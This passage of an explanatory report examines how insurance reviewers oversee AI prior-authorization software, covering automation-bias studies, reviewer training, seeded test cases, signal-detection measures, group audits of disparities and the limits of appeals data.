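The hospital's doctors also had more information than the score used, so information can't be the whole explanation. Part of it may be that the tasks differed. A child protection worker has to decide what to do about every report, starting from what the caller said. The doctors received a prompt to consider a programme that took very few patients, and could easily leave the score's ranking as it was. This is an inference from how the two systems worked, and nobody has tested it.

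De-Arteaga and colleagues also credit the Allegheny workers' experience. The workers had learned to judge reports before the score was introduced, and it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. An insurer could lose this protection as reviewers who learned the job without software are replaced by people who have only worked with it.

The Colorado teams had two further advantages. They read the whole allegation aloud before they looked at the score, and they had to agree on a decision. The tool improved equity more in larger teams, though the county didn't assign team sizes at random. A second person may notice what the first missed or ask why an old conviction should matter, and a reviewer who handles 750 files a month alone doesn't have that help.

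In prior authorization, a reviewer with the full record can have some of the same advantages. Whether she reduces the disparity depends on which errors the extra information helps her find. Suppose that in the invented plan, unread letters from outside clinics cause 200 of the 270 errors in group B but only 60 of the 330 in group A. If the plan puts these letters at the top of the file, reviewers might catch 90% of the errors they reveal, and still 40% of the rest. The wrongful-refusal rate would fall to 2.7% in group A and 4.5% in group B, so group B's rate would be 1.7 times group A's instead of 3.7 times. The reviewers wouldn't need to know anyone's group, but somebody would first have to compare the groups' errors and discover that unread letters caused much of the disparity.

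## Whether training helps reviewers catch errors and bias

Allegheny's child protection workers had learned to judge reports before they saw a risk score. An insurer that hires new reviewers can't count on that experience and may try to replace it with training. The EU's AI Act will require training regardless for people who oversee high-risk systems. Studies show that courses and warnings change what people believe about AI, but have a weaker and less consistent effect on how often people follow wrong advice. No published trial appears to have compared trained with untrained reviewers on discriminatory recommendations, so nobody knows whether training helps people correct a system's bias.

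### Knowledge, skill, willingness and prejudice

Suppose a reviewer in the invented health plan signs the wrongful refusal for the woman with arthritis. The reviewer may not know that the software makes such mistakes, or she may know but not think to look for earlier treatments in letters from other doctors. She may find such a letter and sign anyway because she assumes the software took it into account. Or she may read the letter less generously because of a prejudice she isn't aware of. A course could improve her knowledge, her skill, her willingness to override the software or her awareness of her own prejudice without affecting the other three.

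Error training aims to give reviewers the knowledge, skill and willingness to correct wrong recommendations, whoever they affect. Bias training usually addresses reviewers' own prejudices but not bias in the software, which can harm one group even if no reviewer is prejudiced.

When training makes reviewers more willing to override the AI, it is easy to think they have become more skilled, because both changes increase the number of overrides. Suppose the invented plan's reviewers correct 40% of the AI's wrong recommendations (the catch rate) and overturn 10% of the correct ones. The table shows two training courses that would each raise the catch rate to 60%.

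| Invented health plan, one month | Wrong recommendations corrected (of 600) | Correct recommendations overturned (of 2,400) | Overrides that were right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 240 | 240 | 50% |
| After a course that only makes reviewers more suspicious | 360 | 720 | 33% |
| After a course that makes them more skilled | 360 | 240 | 60% |

Both courses help the same number of people who qualify. But suspicion alone also makes the plan pay for 480 more treatments that don't meet its criteria, which managers probably wouldn't tolerate for long. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that rules out mere suspicion, because it requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

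People can override more of an AI's errors without getting better at telling wrong advice from correct advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared screen designs in an experiment where the AI's advice was wrong in a quarter of the trials. Participants with one display overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice, compared with 35.4% for those with another, but they also overrode more of the correct advice (32.2% against 22.6%). The displays changed how often people disagreed with the AI, but hardly changed how well they chose when to disagree. A training course could easily have the same effect, and an insurer that counted only overrides or corrected errors wouldn't see that its reviewers were also rejecting more correct advice.

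### General courses on AI

The most relevant trial of doctors with AI training took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes how 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

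Physicians given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. The scores seem to average all six cases. If they do, and if the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, physicians given flawed suggestions scored about 28 points lower on those three.

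Some of that loss may be missing help rather than harm. The comparison group had sound advice on every case, so it probably did better than it would have done alone. The trial also had no untrained group. It shows that doctors remain vulnerable after 20 hours of training, but untrained doctors might have lost 14 points, or 30. (The later traffic-light trial in Lahore can't fill this gap, because all of its participants had AI training too.)

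Other evaluations of AI courses measure knowledge or self-rated skill, which are further removed from the decision itself. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people learned about language models by role-playing how developers train one. They scored higher on AI literacy than a control group (55.2 against 51.4), with the clearest gains in knowledge of data and programming. They did not rate themselves significantly better at recognising when an AI was trying to persuade them.

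*Beyond the Black Box* (Stephenson, Daum and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-minute workshop for hospital residents at the Mayo Clinic. The residents gave a fictional case to a language model of their choice and found that different models gave different answers. They then learned to check an answer by rephrasing the question to see if the answer changes, comparing the answer with trusted sources, and asking whether it fits the patient. An insurance reviewer could adapt this method fairly easily, using the patient's record as the trusted source.

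In surveys before and after the workshop, the share of residents who felt confident about appraising AI output rose from 60.4% to 79.5%, and the share concerned about inaccurate predictions rose from 69.8% to 88.6%. Stephenson and colleagues wanted residents to become more confident and more sceptical, but they didn't test whether anyone caught more errors. The surveys were anonymous and fewer people answered the second one, so part of the change may be due to differences in who replied.

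Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for testing whether they catch errors. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software's suggestion was right and only 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence didn't track the software's accuracy. A course that made reviewers more confident without improving their judgment could leave patients worse off, since a confident reviewer has less reason to reopen the file or ask a colleague.

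### Warnings that the AI can be wrong

A warning is the simplest form of error training. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments in which participants imagined that they were doctors diagnosing a fictitious disease. After passing a practice round, participants judged whether pictures of tissue contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI advised them on 60 pictures and was always wrong about one type of sample, which made up ten of the pictures. Participants then judged 25 more pictures without the AI.

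The warning in the first experiment was that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, it was a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misjudged the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Warned, with AI | Not warned, with AI | Warned, AI off | Not warned, AI off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1: "20% wrong", students | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
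| 2: general warning, online participants | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| 3: same general warning, online participants | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

(The figures for the second experiment average two versions of the task.)

The warnings reduced errors in the first two experiments, and in the first, the warning didn't make people worse at judging samples for which the AI's advice was right. In the third, the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Another group in that experiment, who received the warning but never had any AI advice, misjudged only 4% of the same samples. A warning may therefore help, but people who receive one may still make far more errors with the AI than they would alone.

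Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning in the third experiment still gave some protection once the AI was off. They point out that warned participants no longer differed significantly from the group without AI, whereas unwarned participants did. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for this protection is weak.

People followed the AI's wrong advice even though most of them knew it made errors. In the third experiment, more than 80% of both AI groups said they had detected errors, and they estimated the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They also had the skill to do the task, since the group without AI found it easy. But they failed to use this knowledge and skill properly while the AI's answer was on the screen. An insurer's reviewers could therefore learn the software's exact error rate and still sign the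 same refusals.

The wording of a warning may matter. Students who heard that the AI was 80% correct, equivalent to 20% wrong, misjudged 20% of the critical samples. This rate was between those of the other two groups and not significantly different from either. The invented plan could, at no cost, tell its reviewers that one in five recommendations to refuse is wrong, instead of saying that the software is right four times out of five.

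All three experiments used an artificial task and participants who weren't doctors. The paper's "bias" is a consistent mistake about one type of tissue, so the results concern error training and don't show whether a warning would help anyone notice discrimination.

### Practice with failures, and having to answer for decisions

People may learn more from seeing an automated system fail than from reading that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), in which 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who hadn't. The researchers considered such training suitable for reducing complacency, though perhaps not enough to prevent it completely. More checking should lead to more corrected errors, but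 a reviewer can open every document in a file and still misread an important one.

The examples people see first could also matter. Sánchez notes that in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the software's first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. An insurer that introduces its software to new reviewers with a series of successful examples may unintentionally establish the software's credibility in much the same way.

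Too many failures could have the opposite effect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research, reports studies in which trust collapsed after people saw errors, even though the system performed as well as expected. If half the practice files in a course contained a wrong recommendation, reviewers might leave believing that the software is wrong half the time. They would then overturn too many correct refusals, or ignore the software even where it could help. The invented plan could avoid this by using the real error rate of one in five, or by telling reviewers that the practice files contain more errors than usual.

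Accountability affects reviewers' willingness to check an AI's output more than their skill at checking it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. Participants who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. The aid was simple and the participants weren't professionals, so the size of the effect may be different for an insurer's reviewers.

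The result does suggest that managers should take care over what they hold reviewers accountable for. Reviewers have a reason to look for the letter on page 12 if they must justify wrongful refusals, but are discouraged from looking if they must justify every departure from the software. Training people to question the software can't easily compensate for a target like the one reported at naviHealth, where employees were expected to keep patients' stays close to the software's predictions.

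### Professional skill and its loss

Knowing the job well seems to protect reviewers from AI errors more than knowing about AI does, though not fully. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists rated 46% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 20% for inexperienced ones. The two groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a test with only correct suggestions would have missed most of the difference between them.

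Two smaller studies also suggest that wrong AI advice misleads experienced staff less. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on written breast imaging cases. The odds of automation bias among the more advanced residents were about a tenth of those among the others, but with so few people the true effect could be much smaller. Experience can't be randomly assigned, and experienced staff also differ from beginners in age and general trust in technology, so experience may not explain the whole difference. Still, it makes sense that someone who can reach the right answer alone is better able to recognise a wrong one.

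If reviewers become worse at judging cases because software usually does it for them, they lose their best protection against its mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound* describes this deskilling as a recognised risk and recommends training that maintains people's core skills alongside their skill with AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors find precancerous growths. It compares examinations that doctors performed without the software before and after their centre introduced it. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload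 could explain part of the fall. It also concerns a visual skill that doctors use many times a day, and skill at reading medical records may decline more or less than this.

People can also learn to make a system's mistakes themselves. In the third tissue experiment, unwarned participants misjudged 24% of the critical samples after the researchers switched the AI off, compared with 6% in the group that had never used it. Vicente and Matute also cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues (2024), in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. A reviewer who has watched the software refuse requests that lack a record of the cheaper drug may come to treat a missing record as proof that the patient never took it. She could then make the same mistake on a file the software never processed.

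Practice without the software could slow both processes. The invented plan could hide the software's recommendation from reviewers in a random tenth of its files, so they would regularly have to decide for themselves. An earlier section suggested the same step for measuring the software's influence. No trial seems to have established how much unaided practice reviewers need.

### Training against bias

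The study that comes closest to testing bias training is about hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five male applicants for an interview. Two white applicants and two Black, Asian or Hispanic applicants were equally qualified, and the fifth applicant was clearly unsuitable. Participants had four minutes for each of four choices. They made the first without AI, then saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

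Without AI or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white applicants about equally often. With moderately biased recommendations, they favoured each group about as often as the AI did. When the AI recommended only white applicants for well-paid jobs, about 90% of participants' choices had a white majority, and when it recommended only non-white applicants, about 91% had a non-white majority.

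These figures probably overstate what would happen in prior authorization. The four good applicants were equally qualified, so participants could follow the AI's preference among them without choosing a weaker applicant. Most participants also had little or no experience of hiring. When a prior authorization request is wrongly refused, the file usually contains a reason to disagree with the refusal.

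About half of the participants took an implicit association test before choosing, and the rest took it afterwards. The test takes about five minutes and measures how quickly people sort faces or names together with words such as "capable" and "unskilled". Employers often use such tests in courses on unconscious bias. The University of Washington, where most of the researchers work, reported that bias "dropped 13%" when participants took the test first, and said that companies may reduce bias by including the test in hiring training.

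The 13% appears to be in percentage points rather than relative, judging by the coefficients of the published statistical model, though neither the paper nor the announcement specifies this. For well-paid jobs, participants who took the test first were about 13 points more likely to choose mostly Black applicants over white ones, with a similar result for Hispanic applicants. In the comparison with Asian applicants, the change came mainly from participants choosing fewer of them for low-paid jobs, which also runs against the stereotype but didn't get any more Asian applicants an interview.

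The evidence for the effect is fragile. The overall pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was. Wilson and colleagues also found no sign that the effect depended on how biased the AI was (p = 0.62), and their estimates were largest when participants had no AI advice. The test may therefore have reduced people's own stereotyping without making them better at resisting the AI's.

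The test also differs greatly from a training programme. Participants thought it measured their speed and accuracy, nobody taught them how an AI can discriminate, and they took the test and chose applicants in a single session of about 25 minutes. It is unknown whether the effect would last until the following week. An insurer also couldn't use the test to select unprejudiced reviewers, because participants' scores didn't predict their choices.

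More promisingly, people seem to follow biased recommendations less when they recognise the bias. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias followed familiar stereotypes, compared with 49% when it ran against them. Wilson and colleagues infer that people should learn about unfamiliar kinds of bias as well as common ones. They also cite *Michael is better than Mehmet*, which found that people relied less on hiring recommendations once they noticed the bias.

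This matters for health insurance because the bias may not match any stereotype. In an earlier version of the invented plan's problem, the software failed group B because more of its members attended clinics that sent scanned letters. Even an excellent course on racial prejudice might not teach a reviewer about that problem. She needs to know where the software fails and where to look in the file, which is what error training teaches.

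If training reviewers to spot errors raised the catch rate equally for both groups, both would benefit, but the 3.7-fold disparity in the invented plan would remain. To reduce that disparity, the training has to focus on the mistakes that affect group B most.

### A programme worth testing

These studies suggest a training course that an insurer could reasonably try. It would mainly use old files in which the software's recommendation is known to have been wrong, mixed with others in which it was right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists training with known-wrong cases among the conditions for real human oversight, alongside the freedom to override the AI without harming one's career. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians practice on simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice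 and make an independent first assessment of the patient. Neither source tested its proposal.

The practice files should come from the insurer's own system, so that reviewers learn its weaknesses. If the software often misses treatment under a previous insurer, several files should contain that mistake in different forms, including one where a letter mentions the earlier drug but doesn't show that it failed. Otherwise reviewers may learn to approve every request that comes with a letter. Experienced clinicians should agree on the right answers beforehand without seeing the software's recommendations, since past decisions may be wrong.

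A reviewer should get feedback after each decision, while she still remembers her reasons. Everyday work rarely provides this, because few patients appeal and the result of an appeal may take months. The feedback should also cover correct refusals that she overturned, or the training could just teach her to distrust the AI. If she was wrong, she needs to see the page she missed, not just her score.

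Reviewers should also see the software's error rates and their team's, broken down by group. An individual reviewer's rates would be too unreliable after a short course. If a reviewer misses three of five errors in group B and two of five in group A, the difference could easily be chance. Reviewers should also discuss with the monitor what causes the differences between groups, because they can't tell from the rates alone what to look for in the next file.

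To find out whether the course works, the insurer needs the comparison that the trial in Pakistan lacked. *Enhancing Media Literacy* (2024), an experiment on biased news sentences, offers a simple design. Participants first judged 23 sentences. Some groups saw labels marking the biased ones, while a control group saw no labels. Everyone then judged 23 new sentences without labels, which tested whether they had learned to recognise bias unaided. The insurer could similarly randomly assign reviewers to either the course or an ordinary AI class of the same length, then give both groups new files with the software's recommendations but no feedback. Reviewers in the ordinary class could take the course afterwards.

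The test should count how many wrong recommendations each set of reviewers corrects and how many correct ones they overturn, separately for patients in group A and group B. Reviewers could correct more errors just because they are more willing to override the software. More corrections without more mistaken overrides would be good evidence of skill, and a larger rise in corrections for group B would show that the course had reduced the effect of the software's bias.

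Few insurers employ enough reviewers for a trial of training. Suppose a course raises the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch from 40% to 60%, and reviewers differ moderately in ability (an intraclass correlation of 0.1). To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 18 trained and 18 untrained reviewers, each judging ten wrong recommendations. If one recommendation in five is wrong, each reviewer would have to read 50 files, which takes almost 17 hours at 20 minutes a file. Detecting a difference between groups A and B would take a larger trial.

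The invented plan has only four reviewers, so it couldn't run such a trial alone. Several insurers that use the same software could run it together, or the developer could organise it for its customers. Whoever runs it should repeat the test some months later with new files, because by then reviewers will have gone back to working with software that is usually right.

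## Measuring whether the supervision works

An insurer can't run a trial with dozens of reviewers every month, but it needs to know how well its own few reviewers are doing. The EDPS calls human oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. Managers and regulators are likely to look instead at the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers depart from, because the software logs that rate but not the effect on outcomes.

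### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose the invented health plan's reviewers correct 240 of the 600 wrong recommendations to refuse and mistakenly overturn 120 of the 2,400 right ones. Their override rate is 360 out of 3,000, or 12%. If they stopped reading the files and overrode 12% of the recommendations at random, the override rate would be the same, but only 72 of the 360 overrides would be corrections. The other 288 would approve requests that don't meet the plan's criteria, and another 168 people who qualify would go without care.

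Someone has to reread decisions to tell these situations apart. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight and asks for reviews of individual cases alongside the statistics. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the software. In the invented plan, all the remaining wrongful refusals are among these agreements. Rereading only the 360 overrides would show that two thirds of them were right, but would find none of those refusals. A random sample of 200 of the 2,640 agreements would contain about 27 wrongful refusals, which suggests about 360 among all the agreements. The plan could then calculate its catch rate as 240 of 600 wrongful refusals, or 40%.

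Whoever rereads a file should also note whether the reviewer could have reached the right decision. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that only look like control, and suggests analysing afterwards whether reviewers could have changed the outcome. If a doctor's letter never reached the file, better reviewers won't help, and the plan has to fix how it collects records.

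### Telling skill from suspicion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people detect faint signals in noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for an AI system's errors. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error given the evidence they perceive. A reviewer's response bias is their willingness to override the AI.

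A simple model of review assumes that every file gives the reviewer some impression, weak or strong, that the software is wrong. The impression is stronger on average when the software is wrong, but the ranges for right and wrong recommendations overlap. She overrides when the impression passes a certain threshold. If both ranges follow bell curves of the same width, her catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations she overturns) and her mistaken-override rate (the share of right ones she overturns) are enough to calculate her sensitivity (d′) and her threshold (c).

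- d′ = z(catch rate) − z(mistaken-override rate)
- c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(mistaken-override rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. In the example, the catch rate is 40% (z = −0.25) and the mistaken-override rate is 5% (z = −1.64), so d′ is 1.4 and c is 0.9. A d′ of zero means the reviewer can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. A higher c means she wants more evidence before she overrides.

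| Reviewers in the invented plan | Wrong refusals corrected (of 600) | Right refusals overturned (of 2,400) | Override rate | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Override at random | 72 | 288 | 12% | 73% | 0 | 1.2 |
| Reviewers in the example | 240 | 120 | 12% | 84% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Equally skilled, more willing to override | 425 | 480 | 30% | 78% | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| More skilled | 330 | 30 | 12% | 90% | 2.4 | 1.1 |

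Three of these teams have the same override rate, although one is guessing and another is very good. The willing team overrides the AI much more often than the team in the example but is no more skilled.

Overall accuracy can mislead too, because it counts an unjustified approval and a wrongful refusal as equally bad. By that measure, the willing team makes the decisions slightly worse than the software alone, which is right about 80% of these 3,000 files. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, reports that human involvement tends to lower accuracy in tasks where the AI is better than people. It asks how doctors who are right 80% of the time can know when a system that is right 90% of the time has made a mistake. But compared with the team in the example, the willing team gets care for 185 more people who qualify, and the plan pays for 360 more treatments that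 its criteria don't cover. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the treatments cost and what the refusals do to patients. The plan should decide this openly, since otherwise each reviewer will decide for herself.

A change to the screen can move the threshold without anyone noticing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement with the AI, the usual measures, do not reveal such a shift. It reports that when the system helped people weigh hypotheses instead of recommending an answer, they kept about the same threshold as they had without AI. An insurer that redesigns its screen should therefore calculate d′ and c before and after.

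Unfairness is harder to fit into this scheme. A missed letter is an error by any standard, but Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count how often people detect unfairness. If the standard is that people who qualify should face the same risk of refusal in every group, only the monitor can apply it, and the signal she has to detect is a difference between groups.

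### Seeded cases

Rereading decisions is slow because the auditor doesn't know in advance which ones are wrong. An organisation can avoid this with seeded cases, which are test cases with known wrong recommendations, placed among the real cases to see whether the reviewer corrects them. The method has a precedent in healthcare. American laboratories must test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples or face sanctions, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

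*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes how to build such a test by establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified original and introducing one known change. The paper developed the method in chemistry and says that use in patient care would need validation with clinical cases. In the invented plan, two rheumatologists could agree that an old request met the criteria because a letter showed that the patient had tried the cheaper drug. The plan would then change only the software's summary to report no record of the drug and recommend refusal. A reviewer who accepted the recommendation would have missed or misread the letter, and nobody could say that the case was borderline.

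If the invented plan's reviewers caught 20 of 50 seeded cases, their measured catch rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 54%. The plan would know that its reviewers missed many errors, but not whether they had improved slightly since the last test. With 200 cases, the interval would narrow to between 33% and 47%. The plan would also need some test files with correct recommendations to calculate d′.

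Airports have far more experience than insurers with testing people on planted cases. Their X-ray machines project pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these images, seen by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran almost 1,200 covert tests, in which it sent people through with real prohibited items, and officers who did well on the planted images were more likely to catch them. Performance on planted cases can therefore predict performance on real ones, at least in a visual task that takes seconds.

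The same data show how many tests it takes to judge an individual. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between them and not chance. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the result has consequences for the person. Reliability rose with the number of images as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts:

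new reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where r is the present reliability and k is how many times longer the test becomes. By this formula, 0.8 takes about 170 cases and 0.9 about 390.

The airport planted an item in 2.9% of images. At that rate, a reviewer in the invented plan who reads 750 files a month would get about 22 seeded cases, so reaching 100 would take four and a half months and reaching 390 almost a year and a half. The number needed could be quite different for reading files, because it depends on how much the reviewers differ from each other. Still, the small number of cases per reviewer is a good reason to use a month's results to judge the team and not to discipline anyone.

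The seeded cases also have to be hard enough. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues describe found scores for cabin baggage unreliable, possibly because officers caught nearly everything. Seeding may also improve performance, because people tend to overlook rare things. This benefit matters little in the invented plan, where one recommendation in five is wrong, but if better software cut that to one in a hundred, seeded cases could keep reviewers used to finding errors.

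### Recognition and fairness to the reviewers

A seeded case measures how a reviewer ordinarily works only if the reviewer thinks it is real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had people rate X-ray images with fake threats inserted. They found that 34% of the images contained a visible artifact or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe. The share was 8% for items inside bags and 65% for items among loose objects in a tray. Raters found items easier to recognise in less realistic scenes, so poor fakes can inflate reviewers' scores.

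Reviewers may recognize a seeded patient file because the member number isn't in the insurer's database or the same letter appears in two files. Unless the plan has arranged for someone to answer, a reviewer who phones the treating doctor before overriding, as she should, will learn that the patient doesn't exist. Reviewers who learn to spot the tests can be careful only with those. The plan could check for this by asking reviewers, after each round, to guess which files were seeded. If they guess much better than chance, the catch rate doesn't show how well they review real files.

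The officers at the airport knew that the system monitored them, but not which bags contained a planted item. Reviewers should likewise be told that they will be tested, but not on which cases, partly because secret tests would damage their trust in the people whose instructions they are supposed to follow. Some airports reward or penalise officers according to their scores, while EU rules require extra training for those below a threshold. Training seems the better response for an insurer because individual scores are so uncertain. And if the plan penalised only missed errors, a reviewer could protect herself by approving almost every request.

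The plan must never test a reviewer by changing the recommendation on a live request, because a patient would lose care if the reviewer missed the error. It should use copies of closed files without identifying details, and make sure no refusal letter goes out. Testing also takes time that reviewers would otherwise spend on patients. At 20 minutes a file, 87 seeded cases a month across the invented plan would take 29 hours.

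### Auditing the difference between groups

Seeded cases show how reviewers handle errors the plan already knows about. They can't show whether the software makes more errors for one group, because the plan decides how many errors to plant. The plan needs a group audit to detect this, in which experienced clinicians reread a random sample of the refusals the software recommended for each group.

The clinicians should not know what the software recommended, what the first reviewer decided or which group the patient belongs to. The plan should also include some automatic approvals, since otherwise the clinicians would know that the software had recommended refusal in every file.

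In the invented plan, reviewers rereading 200 recommended refusals per group would find about 30% of them wrong for group B and 16% for group A. The gap is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 22, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With 50 files per group, the same percentages would give an interval from about −2 to 30. Because that interval includes zero, a manager who wanted there to be no problem could report that the audit had found no significant difference.

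Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring, too, as a signal detection task. The monitor's sensitivity depends largely on the sample size. If she raises the alarm whenever the interval excludes zero, she would detect the invented plan's bias about 92% of the time with 200 files per group, but only about 39% of the time with 50. A small plan could collect 50 files per group each month and wait four months before drawing a conclusion.

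In the larger audit, clinicians reread 400 files, which takes 133 hours at 20 minutes each. The audit's accuracy depends on their judgment, so if they misjudged one file in ten in either direction, the measured gap would shrink from 14 points to about 11.

The audit also gives a rough idea of whether reviewers catch the same share of errors in both groups. But the 400 files would contain only about 60 errors for group B and 32 for group A, so the plan could be fairly sure that a difference in catch rates was real only if it exceeded about 20 percentage points. An audit large enough to reveal the software's bias may therefore be too small to show whether the reviewers reduce it.

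### People who never applied

Audits of refusals leave out people who never made a request. Some doctors stop asking for a treatment because they expect a refusal, and some patients don't know they could ask.

When doctors stop sending requests, a plan's figures can improve while its members do worse. In the invented plan, the software wrongly recommends refusal for 270 of the 1,370 people in group B who make a request and qualify, or 19.7%. If doctors give up on sending requests for 100 of those 270 people, the rate falls to 13.4% (170 of 1,270). Those 100 people go without care, and no reviewer, seeded case or group audit will reveal them.

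People who were deterred from requesting a treatment don't appear in the files, so a monitor has to look for them elsewhere. She could compare how often members of each group request a treatment when they have the same diagnosis, and ask doctors in clinics where requests have dropped why this happened. A lower rate in one group wouldn't prove that the plan had deterred anyone, since patients' wishes and access to doctors also differ, but she would know where to ask. In a care programme that picks patients by risk score, nobody applies, so the monitor should draw her sample from everyone who has a score.

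### What appeals prove

Monitors can collect appeals data for free, but the share of appeals that succeed covers only the decisions people contest. People often treat it as the error rate of the whole system. The best-known example is the 90% error rate that the lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges for nH Predict. Only 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to The Hospitalist. If that means two in every thousand people who are refused, the 90% figure leaves out the other 998.

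Appeals are not a random sample of refusals, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, a persistent doctor or a relative with time to spare. After the review described at the start of this section, the invented plan issues 2,640 refusals, of which 360 (14%) are wrong. If 100 people appeal, 90 of whom were wrongly refused, and the plan decides every appeal correctly, 90% of appeals succeed. Applying that rate to all the refusals would give 2,376 wrong ones, more than six times the true number.

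The appeals show that at least 90 of the 2,640 refusals, or 3%, were wrong. From the appeals alone, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to nearly 100%, because nobody has reviewed the other 2,540. Rereading a random 200 of those would find about 21 that were wrong. Together with the appeals, this would put the share of wrongful refusals between about 10% and 18%. A modest sample of the people who didn't appeal would narrow the range far more than additional appeals would.

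Two 2026 reports from the US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) should be read with the same caution. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. The 19 insurers in the review cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers two costlier kinds of care after a hospital stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compiles the figures. The last column is the product of the two before it.

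| Care after a hospital stay, June 2024 | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all refusals reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Insurers reversed a similar share of all refusals for the three kinds of care, even though the 95% looks far worse than the 36%. Reversed refusals made up about 2% of requests for skilled nursing, 7% for inpatient rehabilitation and 8% for long-term care hospitals. Someone who ranked the three by success on appeal would put the most pressure on skilled nursing, where reversals affect the smallest share of applicants.

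HHS OIG concludes that the reversals indicate insurers initially refused some people medically necessary care, and that they raise concerns about the refusals nobody appealed. A letter to CMS from the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene applies the 95% reversal rate to all refused requests for post-acute care, but the figure covers only appealed refusals for skilled nursing.

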